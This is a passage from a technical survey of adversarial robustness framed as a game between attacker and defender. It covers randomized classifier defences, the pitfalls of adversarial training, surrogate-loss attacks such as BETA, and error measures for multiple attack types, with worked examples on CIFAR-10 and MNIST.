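- The inputs lie in a complete, separable metric space whose closed balls are compact, such as $\mathbb{R}^d$ with any norm. The attack space $T(x)$ is the closed ball of radius $r$ around $x$.
- The parameters lie in a complete, separable metric space, which does not have to be compact.
- The loss is measurable and lies between 0 and a bound $B$ that is the same for all parameters and inputs.
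- For each $\theta$, the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input. This means that when inputs approach a point, the loss at that point is at least as high as the limit of their losses, so the attacker always has a worst input to choose.

With two labels, the 0–1 loss (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) meets these conditions if the network's score is continuous in the input and the parameters, and a score of exactly 0 counts as an error. The usual cross-entropy loss can grow without limit, so it meets them only if something caps it.

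The theorem represents the attack space by the set $\mathcal{A}_r(P)$, which Meunier and colleagues show is convex and compact. It is convex because an attacker who can produce two distributions can also produce any mixture of them by randomising, whatever the shape of $T(x)$. They add that the theorem also holds for other compact sets of distributions defined by a limit on the cost of transporting the data (Wasserstein uncertainty sets).

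The attacker always has an optimal $Q$, but the defender may only be able to approach the value of the game without reaching it. For every $\delta > 0$ there is therefore an approximate equilibrium, in which the defender's worst-case loss is within $\delta$ of that value. An exact equilibrium exists whenever the defender can reach the value, which is possible if there are finitely many classifiers, or if the parameter space is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, meaning that it cannot jump upwards in the limit. The 0–1 loss can jump upwards, so capping the parameters does not by itself guarantee an exact equilibrium. For example, if a correct score shrinks to 0 as the parameters approach some limit, the loss is 0 before the limit and 1 at the limit.

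Against a fixed mixture, the attacker gains nothing by randomising, because moving each input to a single worst point does just as much damage. Randomising helps the attacker only when the defender can respond to the attack.

The theorem shows that the best mixture reaches the value of the game, but a single classifier may reach it too, so the theorem does not show that randomising helps the defender. In the three-point example, a classifier that always answers −1 has a robust error of ½, compared with ¾ for the coin toss. No defender can get below ½, because the attacker can move every input to 0.

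### When one classifier is enough

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, study the game with two labels and the 0–1 loss, where the defender may assign label 1 to any measurable region of the input space. They prove that in $\mathbb{R}^d$ this game has a pure Nash equilibrium, which consists of one region for the defender and one altered distribution per label for the attacker. The result extends to more general spaces in which any two points have a midpoint.

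The midpoint matters because the attacker uses it to make inputs with different labels look the same. If the two labels are equally common and their inputs have distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$, the lowest possible robust error is

$$R^* = \tfrac12\big[1 - D_r(p_0,p_1)\big].$$

$D_r$ is the smallest possible share of pairs more than $2r$ apart when the inputs of one label are paired with the inputs of the other. If a pair is at most $2r$ apart, the attacker can move both inputs to their midpoint, where every classifier gets one of them wrong. Earlier work established this formula for equally common labels, and Pydi and Jog extend it to unequal label frequencies. In the three-point example every pair is within $2r = 2$, so $D_r = 0$ and the lowest error is ½. The same calculation gives ½ on the line with $r = 0.6$, so randomising gains nothing there.

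*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves similar theorems with two labels for surrogate losses, which training minimises in place of the 0–1 loss. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) notes that the best function may not have finite scores. This happens, for example, with the logistic loss on the line when $r = 0.3$.

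Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, show how to turn a randomised classifier into a deterministic one that is at least as robust. Call the labels 0 and 1, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers 1. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h^t$ be the deterministic classifier that answers 1 when $h(x) > t$. If $R$ is the robust error under an ideal attack, then

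$$R(h) \;\ge\; \int_0^1 R(h^t)\,dt \;\ge\; \inf_t R(h^t).$$

The second inequality holds because an average is never below its smallest term. The first depends on there being only two labels. When the true label is 0, the permitted point where $h$ is highest is the worst one for every threshold classifier. The attacker can therefore use the same altered input against all of them, and the defender gains nothing by hiding which threshold is in use. The first inequality becomes an equality if $h$ is continuous or takes finitely many values.

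In the three-point example, with −1 treated as label 0, $h$ is ½ on both sides and 0 in the middle. A threshold below ½ gives a classifier that answers 1 on both sides and has a robust error of 1. A threshold of ½ or more gives the classifier that always answers −1, which has a robust error of ½. The average robust error over all thresholds is ¾, the same as for the coin toss.

This construction also covers common randomised defences. If the defender draws from a finite list of classifiers, each threshold classifier is a weighted vote among them. If the defender adds random noise to the input, the threshold classifier is a form of randomised smoothing with a cut-off that can differ from ½.

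### Which classifiers the defender may use

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in which classifiers the defender may use. Meunier and colleagues allow any set that meets their conditions, including a set of two. Pydi and Jog allow every classifier whose region labelled 1 is measurable. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomising over finitely many classifiers gains nothing if the set of regions labelled 1 is closed under union and intersection. For example, the robust error of a fair coin toss between two classifiers is the average of the robust errors of a classifier that answers 1 if either of them does and a classifier that answers 1 only if both do. At least one of these new classifiers is therefore as good as the coin toss, so a defender who may use both gains nothing by tossing the coin.

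Linear classifiers do not have this property, since the union of two half-planes is usually not a half-plane. Networks of a fixed size need not have it either. For restricted sets like these, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for the gain from a mixture:

$$R(h_\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}\big[R(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\pi(x,y)\big].$$

The first term is the average robust error of the members. $\pi(x,y)$ is the matching penny gap, named after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For a given input, it is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool individually, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that it can fool with a single altered input. In the three-point example, the gap is ½ at input 0 and zero elsewhere. Half the data are at 0, so the average gap is ¼, and subtracting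 it from the members' average error of 1 gives ¾.

A mixture is therefore never worse than the average of its members, but it may well be worse than the best one. It beats the best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average error and the best member's error. Classifiers with parallel boundaries have no gap, because the same altered input fools all the vulnerable ones.

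Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points in the plane where no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a robust error of 1/4. The difference of 1/12 comes from one input with probability 1/6 and a gap of 1/2. Their threshold theorem implies that some deterministic vote between the two classifiers also has a robust error of at most 1/4, but this vote is not linear.

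The gain from randomising in the second theorem of Pinot and colleagues comes from a penalty on the attacker that the threshold theorem does not include, not from the set of classifiers. Their defender may use the sign of any continuous function, and this set is already closed under union and intersection because the larger or smaller of two continuous functions is also continuous. Without the penalty, a mixture in their setting cannot beat the best that deterministic classifiers can achieve.

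### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, randomising can help even a defender who can use any classifier. Suppose three equally likely inputs, labelled A, B and C, sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.55. The regions the attacker can reach from any two inputs overlap, but no point lies in all three regions, because the centre is about 0.577 from each corner.

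A deterministic classifier must give one label at each point of an overlap, so the attacker can make it misclassify at least one of any two inputs. At most one of the three inputs is therefore safe, and the robust error is at least 2/3. A classifier that always answers A has a robust error of exactly 2/3.

Now suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose between two classifiers. On heads, the classifier answers A where the spaces of A and B overlap, B where those of B and C overlap, and C where those of C and A overlap. On tails, it answers with the other label in each overlap. Both classifiers give the correct label outside the overlaps. Either classifier alone fails on all three inputs, but the attacker has to pick an overlap for each input before the toss, so every choice succeeds with probability ½. The robust error is therefore ½, which is lower than any deterministic classifier can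 achieve. The defender cannot get below ½, because the attacker can send each input to one of its two neighbouring midpoints with equal probability, which makes two labels equally likely at each midpoint.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues credit Trillos and colleagues with an earlier example of such a gap. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study data with separate possible inputs, as in the triangle. They translate the problem into set packing, a standard problem of selecting as many sets as possible without choosing two that conflict. This lets them identify three conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help, though meeting them does not guarantee a gain. They also construct several distributions where randomising considerably reduces the best achievable error.

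For critical decisions, a defender may want the same input to get the same label every time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) achieves this by fixing the random draws in advance and taking a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. When the attacker has finitely many options, a number of draws proportional to the logarithm of the number of options is enough to keep the vote's robust error closely related to that of the original randomised classifier. The two errors can still differ. In the triangle, a majority vote over an odd number of coin tosses always reproduces one of the two classifiers, so the robust error rises from ½ to 1.

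### Experiments and stronger attacks

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks. They trained the first with adversarial training and the second with ordinary training on images altered to fool the first. At test time they used the second network with probability 0.2. Their attacks targeted the weighted pair and ran for 100 iterations. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 | Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, $\ell_2$ limit 0.8 |
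|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 42% | 35% |
| Mixture | 80% | 55% | 53% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, the mixture raised accuracy under PGD from 26% to 40%.

The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to believe. Suppose the first network in the mixture is about as robust as the adversarially trained network in the table. An attacker could then ignore the second network and attack only the first, which would be right on 42% of images. Even if the second network were right on every image, the accuracy of the mixture would be at most

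$$0.8 \times 0.42 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.536.$$

The reported accuracy of 55% is higher than this limit. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the limit is 48% and the reported accuracy is 53%. So the attacks on the pair were probably weaker than an attack on the first network alone. The theorem doesn't support the result either, because it would require a penalty of more than 0.2 for each altered image, and the attacks in this test had no penalty.

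Meunier and colleagues found a much smaller gain. They trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, adapted to mixtures. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by a little more than 1%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each result was the better of two runs, and they say it is difficult to draw precise conclusions.

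Their results were clearer in a simulation with ten random linear classifiers in the plane, where the best mixture had a lower robust error than the best single classifier once the attacker could move points by more than 2. This is the restricted setting in which the theory allows a gain. To find the weights of a mixture of $m$ given classifiers, their algorithm repeatedly attacks the current mixture and moves weight away from the classifiers with high loss. After $N$ rounds, the best mixture found is within

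$$2\delta + 2B\sqrt{m/N}$$

of the optimum on the training data, where $\delta$ is the error in estimating each classifier's loss under the ideal attack. With two classifiers, $B = 1$ and a perfect attack, 10,000 rounds bring the excess below 0.03. However, finding the ideal attack is usually NP-hard, so $\delta$ may be large for real networks.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that PGD can misjudge mixtures even when it is adapted to them. The three-point example shows how this can happen. Let the scores be $-x-\tfrac12$ for $f_1$ and $x-\tfrac12$ for $f_2$, and train with the logistic loss. At input 0, the gradient for $f_1$ points left and the gradient for $f_2$ points right with equal strength, so the gradient of the average loss is zero. If PGD starts there, it doesn't move and finds no error, although a move of 1 in either direction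 would fool one of the two classifiers.

Their own attack, called ARC, avoids this by treating the classifiers one at a time. For each classifier, it takes the current change to the input and adds enough of the change that would best fool that classifier. It then rescales the result to the permitted size and keeps it only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. In the example, ARC would first move the input left and fool $f_1$, which halves the accuracy. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, this work showed that the training methods of Pinot and colleagues and of Meunier and colleagues were inadequate. Dbouk and Shanbhag called for better ways to train randomised ensembles.

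In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag show that a random choice among classifiers never has a higher robust error than the worst of them. An ordinary ensemble, which adds up the members' scores, has no such guarantee, and they construct two linear classifiers whose sum is less robust than either one. This doesn't contradict the threshold theorem, which guarantees only that some vote is at least as good as the random choice, not that every vote is.

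All these results measure expected error over one draw per input, so they favour the defender if the attacker can try again. Lucas and colleagues (2023) study attackers who make several independent attempts and need only one to succeed. If an altered input fools a mixture with probability ½, an attacker who submits it ten times succeeds at least once with probability above 99.9%.

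## Why can adversarial training fail to reach the game's solution?

When the defender moves first, the value of the single-attack game is the lowest robust error that any permitted model can guarantee. Poor training can leave a model's robust error above this value, and a weak attack procedure makes the measured error lower than the true robust error. A reported robust error can therefore be above or below the game's value.

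### Alternating best replies

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) treat adversarial training as a zero-sum game played repeatedly. In each round, the attacker alters the data in the way that does the most damage to the previous model. The defender then picks the model that does best on the altered data, as if the attack would stay the same.

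Their classifier is linear. It computes a score $w\cdot x$ and answers 1 or −1 according to the sign. The loss on an altered input $x'$ is

$$\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x') + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

where the first term is zero once the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and the second penalises large weights. The attacker may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. Given the label $y$, feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$ and is independent of the other features. Balcan and colleagues call a feature robust if $|\mu_i| > \varepsilon$ and non-robust otherwise.

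The worst alteration of feature $i$ is $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ for every input. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight, this alteration moves its mean for label 1 to zero or below. The feature then carries no information or indicates the wrong label, so the defender's best reply gives it a weight of zero or less. If the weight is negative, the next attack pushes the feature the other way and the weight changes sign again.

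Suppose there is one robust feature equal to $y$ and 100 weak features each equal to $0.1y$, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If $\lambda$ is small, the defender's best reply is the shortest weight vector that gives every altered input a score equal to its label. This vector is $w = m/\|m\|_2^2$, where $m$ is the altered input for label 1. The table shows the inputs for label 1; for label −1, all the signs are reversed.

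| Round | Robust feature, each weak feature | Weights in reply | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 1, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.050 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8, −0.1 | 0.49, −0.061 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.083, 0.031 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8, −0.1 | 0.49, −0.061 | 1 | 1 |

Round 3 repeats round 1, so the cycle never ends. Each model classifies its own training data perfectly but gets every input wrong under the next attack. The game's value is still 0, because a classifier that uses only the robust feature makes no errors.

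The weights could alternate in sign and still converge by shrinking towards zero. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for data with one feature that gives the correct label with probability $p$ and many weak features with means below $\varepsilon/2$. The weights never converge if the variances are bounded and both $\lambda$ and the number of weak features are large enough.

### The equilibrium that training misses

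The game has a pure Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on all non-robust features. In the example, the equilibrium attack moves each weak feature by only 0.1, which makes it zero for both labels. The defender then has no reason to use these features, and the attacker gains nothing by moving them further. A shift of 0.2 would make them informative again, with the opposite sign.

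Pinot and colleagues found no pure equilibrium in their game because their attacker is penalized for changing an input. The attacker in the game considered here faces no such penalty, so changing features that the classifier ignores can still be a best response.

For a linear classifier, the defender can find the equilibrium by putting the formula for the worst attack into the loss:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2.$$

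The attack now changes as the defender chooses the weights. A positive weight $w_i$ on a weak feature adds $0.1w_i$ to the score, but the attack subtracts $0.2w_i$, so the best weight is zero.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on synthetic data with about 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the closed-form method reached 70% on both. On MNIST digits 0 and 1, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 64/255, the closed-form method had about 80% robust accuracy after ten rounds, compared with about 20% for alternating training. Robust accuracy near zero can therefore result from the training method, so it does not show that higher robust accuracy is impossible.

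### One gradient step at a time

In the MNIST experiment, the defender took five gradient steps per attack. With only one step per attack, the two methods were about equally robust. A second step lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by 10%, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20%.

The one-step result follows from the formulas, although Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. At the current weights, the gradient of the loss on the attacked input equals the gradient of the closed-form loss, as long as no weight is exactly zero. The methods differ only when the defender takes another step against an outdated attack. Ordinary adversarial training computes a new attack for every step, so the cycle of full best replies describes it poorly. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that adversarial training of a network converges to a robust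 solution on one kind of structured data with robust and non-robust features.

Individual training steps can also fail. Mądry and colleagues justified them with Danskin's theorem, which they took to show that the gradient at an ideal attack always gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, where the step raises the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate.

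This can happen when several attacks are equally good. Take the example again, with weight 1 on the robust feature and 0 on the others. The score under attack is 0.8, however the attacker moves the weak features. Suppose the attacker happens to move them all by 0.2 against the label. Ignoring the small penalty on weights, a gradient step of size $\eta$ raises the robust weight by $0.8\eta$ and lowers each weak weight by $0.1\eta$. The new score under the ideal attack is

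$$0.8 + 0.64\eta - 3\eta = 0.8 - 2.36\eta,$$

so even a tiny step makes the classifier less robust. A step is safe only if it lowers the loss under all the tied attacks.

Latorre and colleagues propose a different update rule based on this reading of the theorem. They acknowledge that PGD training still works better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which is a common design, and that current theory can't explain why.

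### An attacker with the wrong target

So far the attacker has been able to find the input with the highest loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this may be the wrong input. Because classification error gives no useful gradient, training uses a smooth surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. With base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is never below the error, since the model gives the true label of a misclassified input a probability of at most ½, which makes the loss at least 1.

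A defender who pushes this upper bound down also limits the error. An attacker who pushes it up need not cause any mistake. Suppose an attacker can produce either of these outputs from a classifier with ten labels:

- The true label has probability 0.11, one other label has 0.09 and the remaining eight have 0.10 each. The loss is about 3.2 and the answer is correct.
- The true label has probability 0.49 and one other label has 0.51. The loss is about 1.0 and the answer is wrong.

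An attacker who maximises the loss picks the correct answer.

Robey and colleagues also give a worked example with a linear classifier in the plane. Its scores for three labels are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0,-1)$, its true label is the first, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.8 in $\ell_2$ distance. The cross-entropy loss is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. If the attacker instead moves the input diagonally to about $(0.57,-0.43)$, the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, and the classifier is wrong. The true label has a probability of about 38% at the first point and 40% at the second, so the loss is higher at the point that is classified correctly. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would therefore find no error here, although the true robust error on this input is 1.

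This cannot happen with two labels. Cross-entropy then depends only on the difference between the true label's score and the other label's score, so the input with the highest loss is also the most likely to be misclassified.

### Giving the two sides different objectives

Robey and colleagues let the attacker maximise a margin instead. If $f_\theta(x)_j$ is the score for label $j$, the new problem is

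$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x^*,y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad x^* \in \arg\max_{x'\in T(x)}\;\max_{j\ne y}\;\big(f_\theta(x')_j-f_\theta(x')_y\big).$$

The margin is positive exactly when a wrong label scores higher than the true one, so an attacker that maximises it perfectly finds a mistake whenever one exists. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

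Robey and colleagues say that the usual zero-sum version "voids all guarantees" on robustness, which is too strong. With base-2 cross-entropy and ideal attacks,

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x^*,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in T(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The usual objective on the right is still an upper bound on robust error, though a looser one. If its average were 0.1, the robust error would be at most 10%. But this bound holds only for the loss, and the share of mistakes at the loss-maximising inputs can be far below the robust error, as in the three-label example.

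A model with nearly the lowest worst-case loss can also be far from the lowest robust error, even with two labels. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, recalls an example in which the inputs of both labels are spread evenly over a ball whose radius is the attacker's limit. A classifier gives the score $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre, where it gives $-1/n$. As $n$ grows, its worst-case loss approaches the minimum for any convex surrogate. Yet its robust error is 1, because the attacker can move every input labelled 1 to the centre, and the classifier already mislabels nearly all the others. A classifier that always gives the same label has a robust error of only ½. No convex surrogate avoids such failures for every data distribution, but Frank considers them atypical and proves bounds on how fast robust error falls as the surrogate loss falls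 when they do not occur.

Robey and colleagues implement their formulation with an attack called BETA (best targeted attack). For each wrong label, it runs a separate gradient search to increase that label's margin over the true label, then keeps the altered input with the largest margin. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so BETA runs nine searches per image. Their training method, BETA-AT, applies BETA to the training images and takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss for the altered images. In a deep network, the searches can still miss the largest margin, so the guarantee for an ideal attacker does not fully apply.

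BETA's estimates of robust accuracy on nine highly ranked CIFAR-10 networks were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. BETA also ran about five times faster on average. However, a version of AutoPGD that also targets each wrong label did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from targeting the labels separately, which AutoAttack already did.

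### Robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues also claim that their formulation eliminates robust overfitting, a common problem in which a network's robust accuracy keeps rising on training images as training continues, but peaks and then falls on test images.

They trained small CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and attacked each with five procedures. The table gives the lowest of the five accuracies because it is closest to the true robust accuracy. "Best" is the version of the network that did best on separate validation images during training, and "last" is the final version. TRADES and MART are adversarial training methods with modified losses.

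| Training method | Clean accuracy, best | Lowest accuracy under attack, best | Lowest accuracy under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 82.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

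BETA-AT hardly loses any robustness by the end of training, but its advantage nearly disappears if training with the other methods stops at the right time. The new objective therefore makes training steadier without making the best network much more robust. It also needs considerably more computation.

The network trained on one-step attacks finished training with 94% accuracy under the one-step attack but 0% under AutoPGD, so the 94% was a misleading measure of its robustness. Its accuracy on clean images was 75%, and an ideal attack could never leave accuracy higher than that.

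It is less clear that the surrogate causes robust overfitting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute it to the usual practice of cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of the defender's gradient steps, partway through training. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust overfitting began whenever they made this cut and did not appear without it. They argue that smaller steps let the network memorise the non-robust features in attacked training images. For example, if the network learns to label an attacked cat image "cat" even though the attack has added dog-like features, it may treat those features as signs of a cat, which makes images of real dogs easier to attack.

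One of their tests supports this quite directly. They collected attacked training images that an early version of the network had misclassified. Later versions still classified fewer than 25% of them correctly without the cut, but most of them correctly after it. Mistakes on the test images also became more symmetric between pairs of labels, as the explanation predicts.

In their experiments, a smaller cut in the learning rate reduced the overfitting without changing the surrogate, so the mismatch between loss and error cannot be the whole cause. Strengthening the attacker also helped. BETA-AT trains against a more thorough attack, so its results fit this explanation as well as the one Robey and colleagues give.

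### What is known about convergence

Recent theory is most complete for games with a payoff table, like the earlier one with two classifiers and two attacks. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) considers players who take turns adjusting their mixed strategies by gradient steps, and proves that play starting close enough to an equilibrium converges at a rate proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. *AltGDA Achieves Global $O(1/T)$ Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) extends this rate to any starting point, but only for the average of the strategies over all rounds, and the final strategies need not approach an equilibrium.

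In the two-by-two table, a defender who keeps switching uses each classifier half the time, and this average is the equilibrium mixture. With neural networks, the corresponding defence would keep the networks from many rounds and choose among them at random. Adversarial training normally keeps only one network, so these theorems don't cover the network it produces.

Exact best replies can fail to converge even when the payoff is strictly convex for the minimiser and strictly concave for the maximiser. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that they converge under these conditions, but the payoff $x^2/4 + xy - y^2/4$ is a counterexample. The minimiser's best reply is $x=-2y$ and the maximiser's is $y=2x$. If the players take turns starting from $y=1$, they move to $x=-2$, $y=-4$, $x=8$, and so on, away from the equilibrium at zero.

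Adversarial training of a deep network has neither property. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) describes this case as less explored and notes that algorithms for it commonly aim for points that satisfy only local conditions for a solution. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) notes that plain gradient play can diverge when both players are neural networks, even with two layers and smooth activations.

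Even a linear model can be hard to train against an attacker that solves the inner maximisation exactly at every step. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies this case for least-squares regression. Without an attack or label noise, a suitable constant learning rate brings the model steadily closer to the best one, but under attack no constant learning rate guarantees this. This is probably because the attacked examples still have a positive loss at the best model, so the gradient steps do not shrink to zero there. When training does settle, it reaches the solution of an ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights, and the size of the penalty depends on the training dynamics as well as the attack.

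## How does the game change when the attacker has several attacks?

So far the attacker has had one attack space, which the defender knew. Real attackers can choose between noise, small shifts, colour changes and much else, so a defence against only one type may offer little protection. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) proposed minimising a classifier's risk under the strongest of several attacks, but left the computation to future work.

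"Strongest" can mean several things. The attacker may have to use one attack on the whole test set, may pick a different attack for each input, or may apply two attacks to the same input. Each gives a different robust error.

The examples in *Machine vs Machine* include the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, which are procedures that can search the same attack space rather than separate attack types. Running several procedures on one space gives a better estimate of the error under the ideal attack, while adding a second space gives the attacker new options. A test that runs AutoAttack's four procedures with one $\ell_\infty$ limit is therefore a single-attack test.

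### Knowledge sets and moves

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, define a game for any number of attacks. They call the ideal attack $P_T$ a perturbation function.

A knowledge set is the set of perturbation functions that the defence algorithm may use when it selects a model. In their slides on *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues give queries as an example, so the algorithm could request altered versions of training images only from attacks in its knowledge set.

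The game has three steps.

1. The environment sets a threshold $\gamma$ and a set $K$ of attacks that can occur at test time, which may be infinite. It also sets the defender's knowledge set $K_D$, which may not contain more attacks than $K$.
2. The defender chooses a defence algorithm and obtains a model $M$ from the training data, using only the attacks in $K_D$.
3. The defender wins if

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}(M;K)}{\min_{M^*\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{err}(M^*;K)}\le\gamma,$$

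and otherwise the attacker wins. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models open to the defender, and $\mathrm{err}$ is some measure of error over all the attacks in $K$.

The environment only fixes the conditions of the game and is not a player with aims of its own. The attacker doesn't move either, because the attacks are already ideal and the definition of $\mathrm{err}$ determines how the attacker chooses among them. Much of the game therefore depends on that definition.

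The defender has full knowledge if $K_D = K$. Otherwise there is a knowledge mismatch, which raises the separate problem of defending against unknown attacks. The size limit in step 1 applies only to the number of attacks the defender knows, so a defender may know one attack and face a completely different one. The limit also rules out a defender who prepares for three attacks and faces only one of them, though nothing else in the game seems to require this.

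### Ten inputs and two attacks

Suppose a model correctly classifies all ten inputs in a test set when they are unaltered. Attack A makes it misclassify inputs 1 to 3, and attack B makes it misclassify inputs 3 to 6. Neither attack alone works on inputs 7 and 8, but applying one after the other does.

| Measure | How the attacker chooses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Draws a type at random, whatever the model or input | 0.35 |
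| Worst-type error | Picks one type for all inputs, knowing the model | 0.4 |
| Per-attack error | No single attacker; each type has its own limit | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Union error | Picks the worst type for each input | 0.6 |
| Composed error | Applies types one after another to the same input | 0.8 |

Let $\mathrm{err}(M;T)$ be the robust error under the ideal attack from $T$. The average error is $\sum_T w_T\,\mathrm{err}(M;T)$, where $w_T$ is how often the attacker uses that attack. With equal weights on A and B, it is 0.35. If the attacker uses A 90% of the time, it is 0.31. This measure fits a defender who faces many attackers, each with one attack, and knows how common each attack is. It assumes that these frequencies stay the same whatever the defender does. If attackers notice that B works better and all switch to it, the error rises to 0.4.

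The worst-type error, $\max_T \mathrm{err}(M;T)$, fits an attacker who can find out which attack works best on the model but has to use it on every input, perhaps because each attack takes a lot of work to set up.

Per-attack error records the model's error under each attack separately, and the defender must keep each error within its own limit. The defender can therefore accept more errors under one attack than under another. If every attack has the same absolute limit, the defender wins exactly when the worst-type error is within that limit. Per-attack error only loosely models robustness against the union of the attacks, although Dai and colleagues say it can be used for this. In the example, both errors are within a limit of 0.4, but an attacker who chooses the attack type for each input fools the model on six inputs out of ten.

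The union error measures the damage from that attacker:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{T\in K}\ell\big(M(P_T(x,y,M)),y\big)\Big].$$

The union error takes the maximum over attacks for each input and then averages over inputs, whereas the worst-type error averages over inputs first and then takes the maximum. The names in the literature do not make this difference clear. *MultiRobustBench* uses "worst case error" for the worst-type error, while the 2024 position paper by Dai and colleagues uses "worst case over attacks" for the union error. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) also marks the union error with "max".

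Tramèr and Boneh think the average error shows most clearly how robustness to one type of attack trades off against robustness to another, but they prefer the union error for security. Dai and colleagues also consider union and composed error more realistic in security-critical applications, since an attacker would probably keep exploiting any weakness. The union error seems right for an attacker who can test several altered versions of an input before sending one, but it overstates the danger from an attacker who has only one type of attack.

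### Why the measures come in this order

For any model, and any weights that add up to 1,

$$\sum_T w_T\,\mathrm{err}(M;T)\;\le\;\max_T\mathrm{err}(M;T)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_T \ell_T\Big]\;\le\;\sum_T\mathrm{err}(M;T),$$

where $\ell_T$ is the loss on an input under the ideal attack from $T$.

The first inequality holds because an average never exceeds its largest term. The second holds because, on every input, the loss under any one type is at most the loss under the worst type for that input. This remains true after averaging over inputs, so it holds for the type with the highest error. The third holds because the sum counts every input on which some attack succeeds at least once. In the example, the four numbers are 0.35, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the last exceeds the third by 0.1 because it counts input 3 twice.

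The average and worst-type errors are equal when every type in use has the same error. The worst-type and union errors are equal when one type fools the model on every input where any type does. If B had fooled the model on inputs 1 to 4 instead, the union error would have been 0.4.

The errors under each attack do not determine the union error. If two attacks produce errors of 0.3 and 0.4, the union error can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how many inputs both attacks succeed on. Computing it requires a record of which inputs each attack succeeded on, so readers cannot compute it from a paper that reports only the accuracy under each attack.

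With two attacks and equal weights, the union and average errors together show how much the failures overlap. The share of inputs that fall to exactly one attack is

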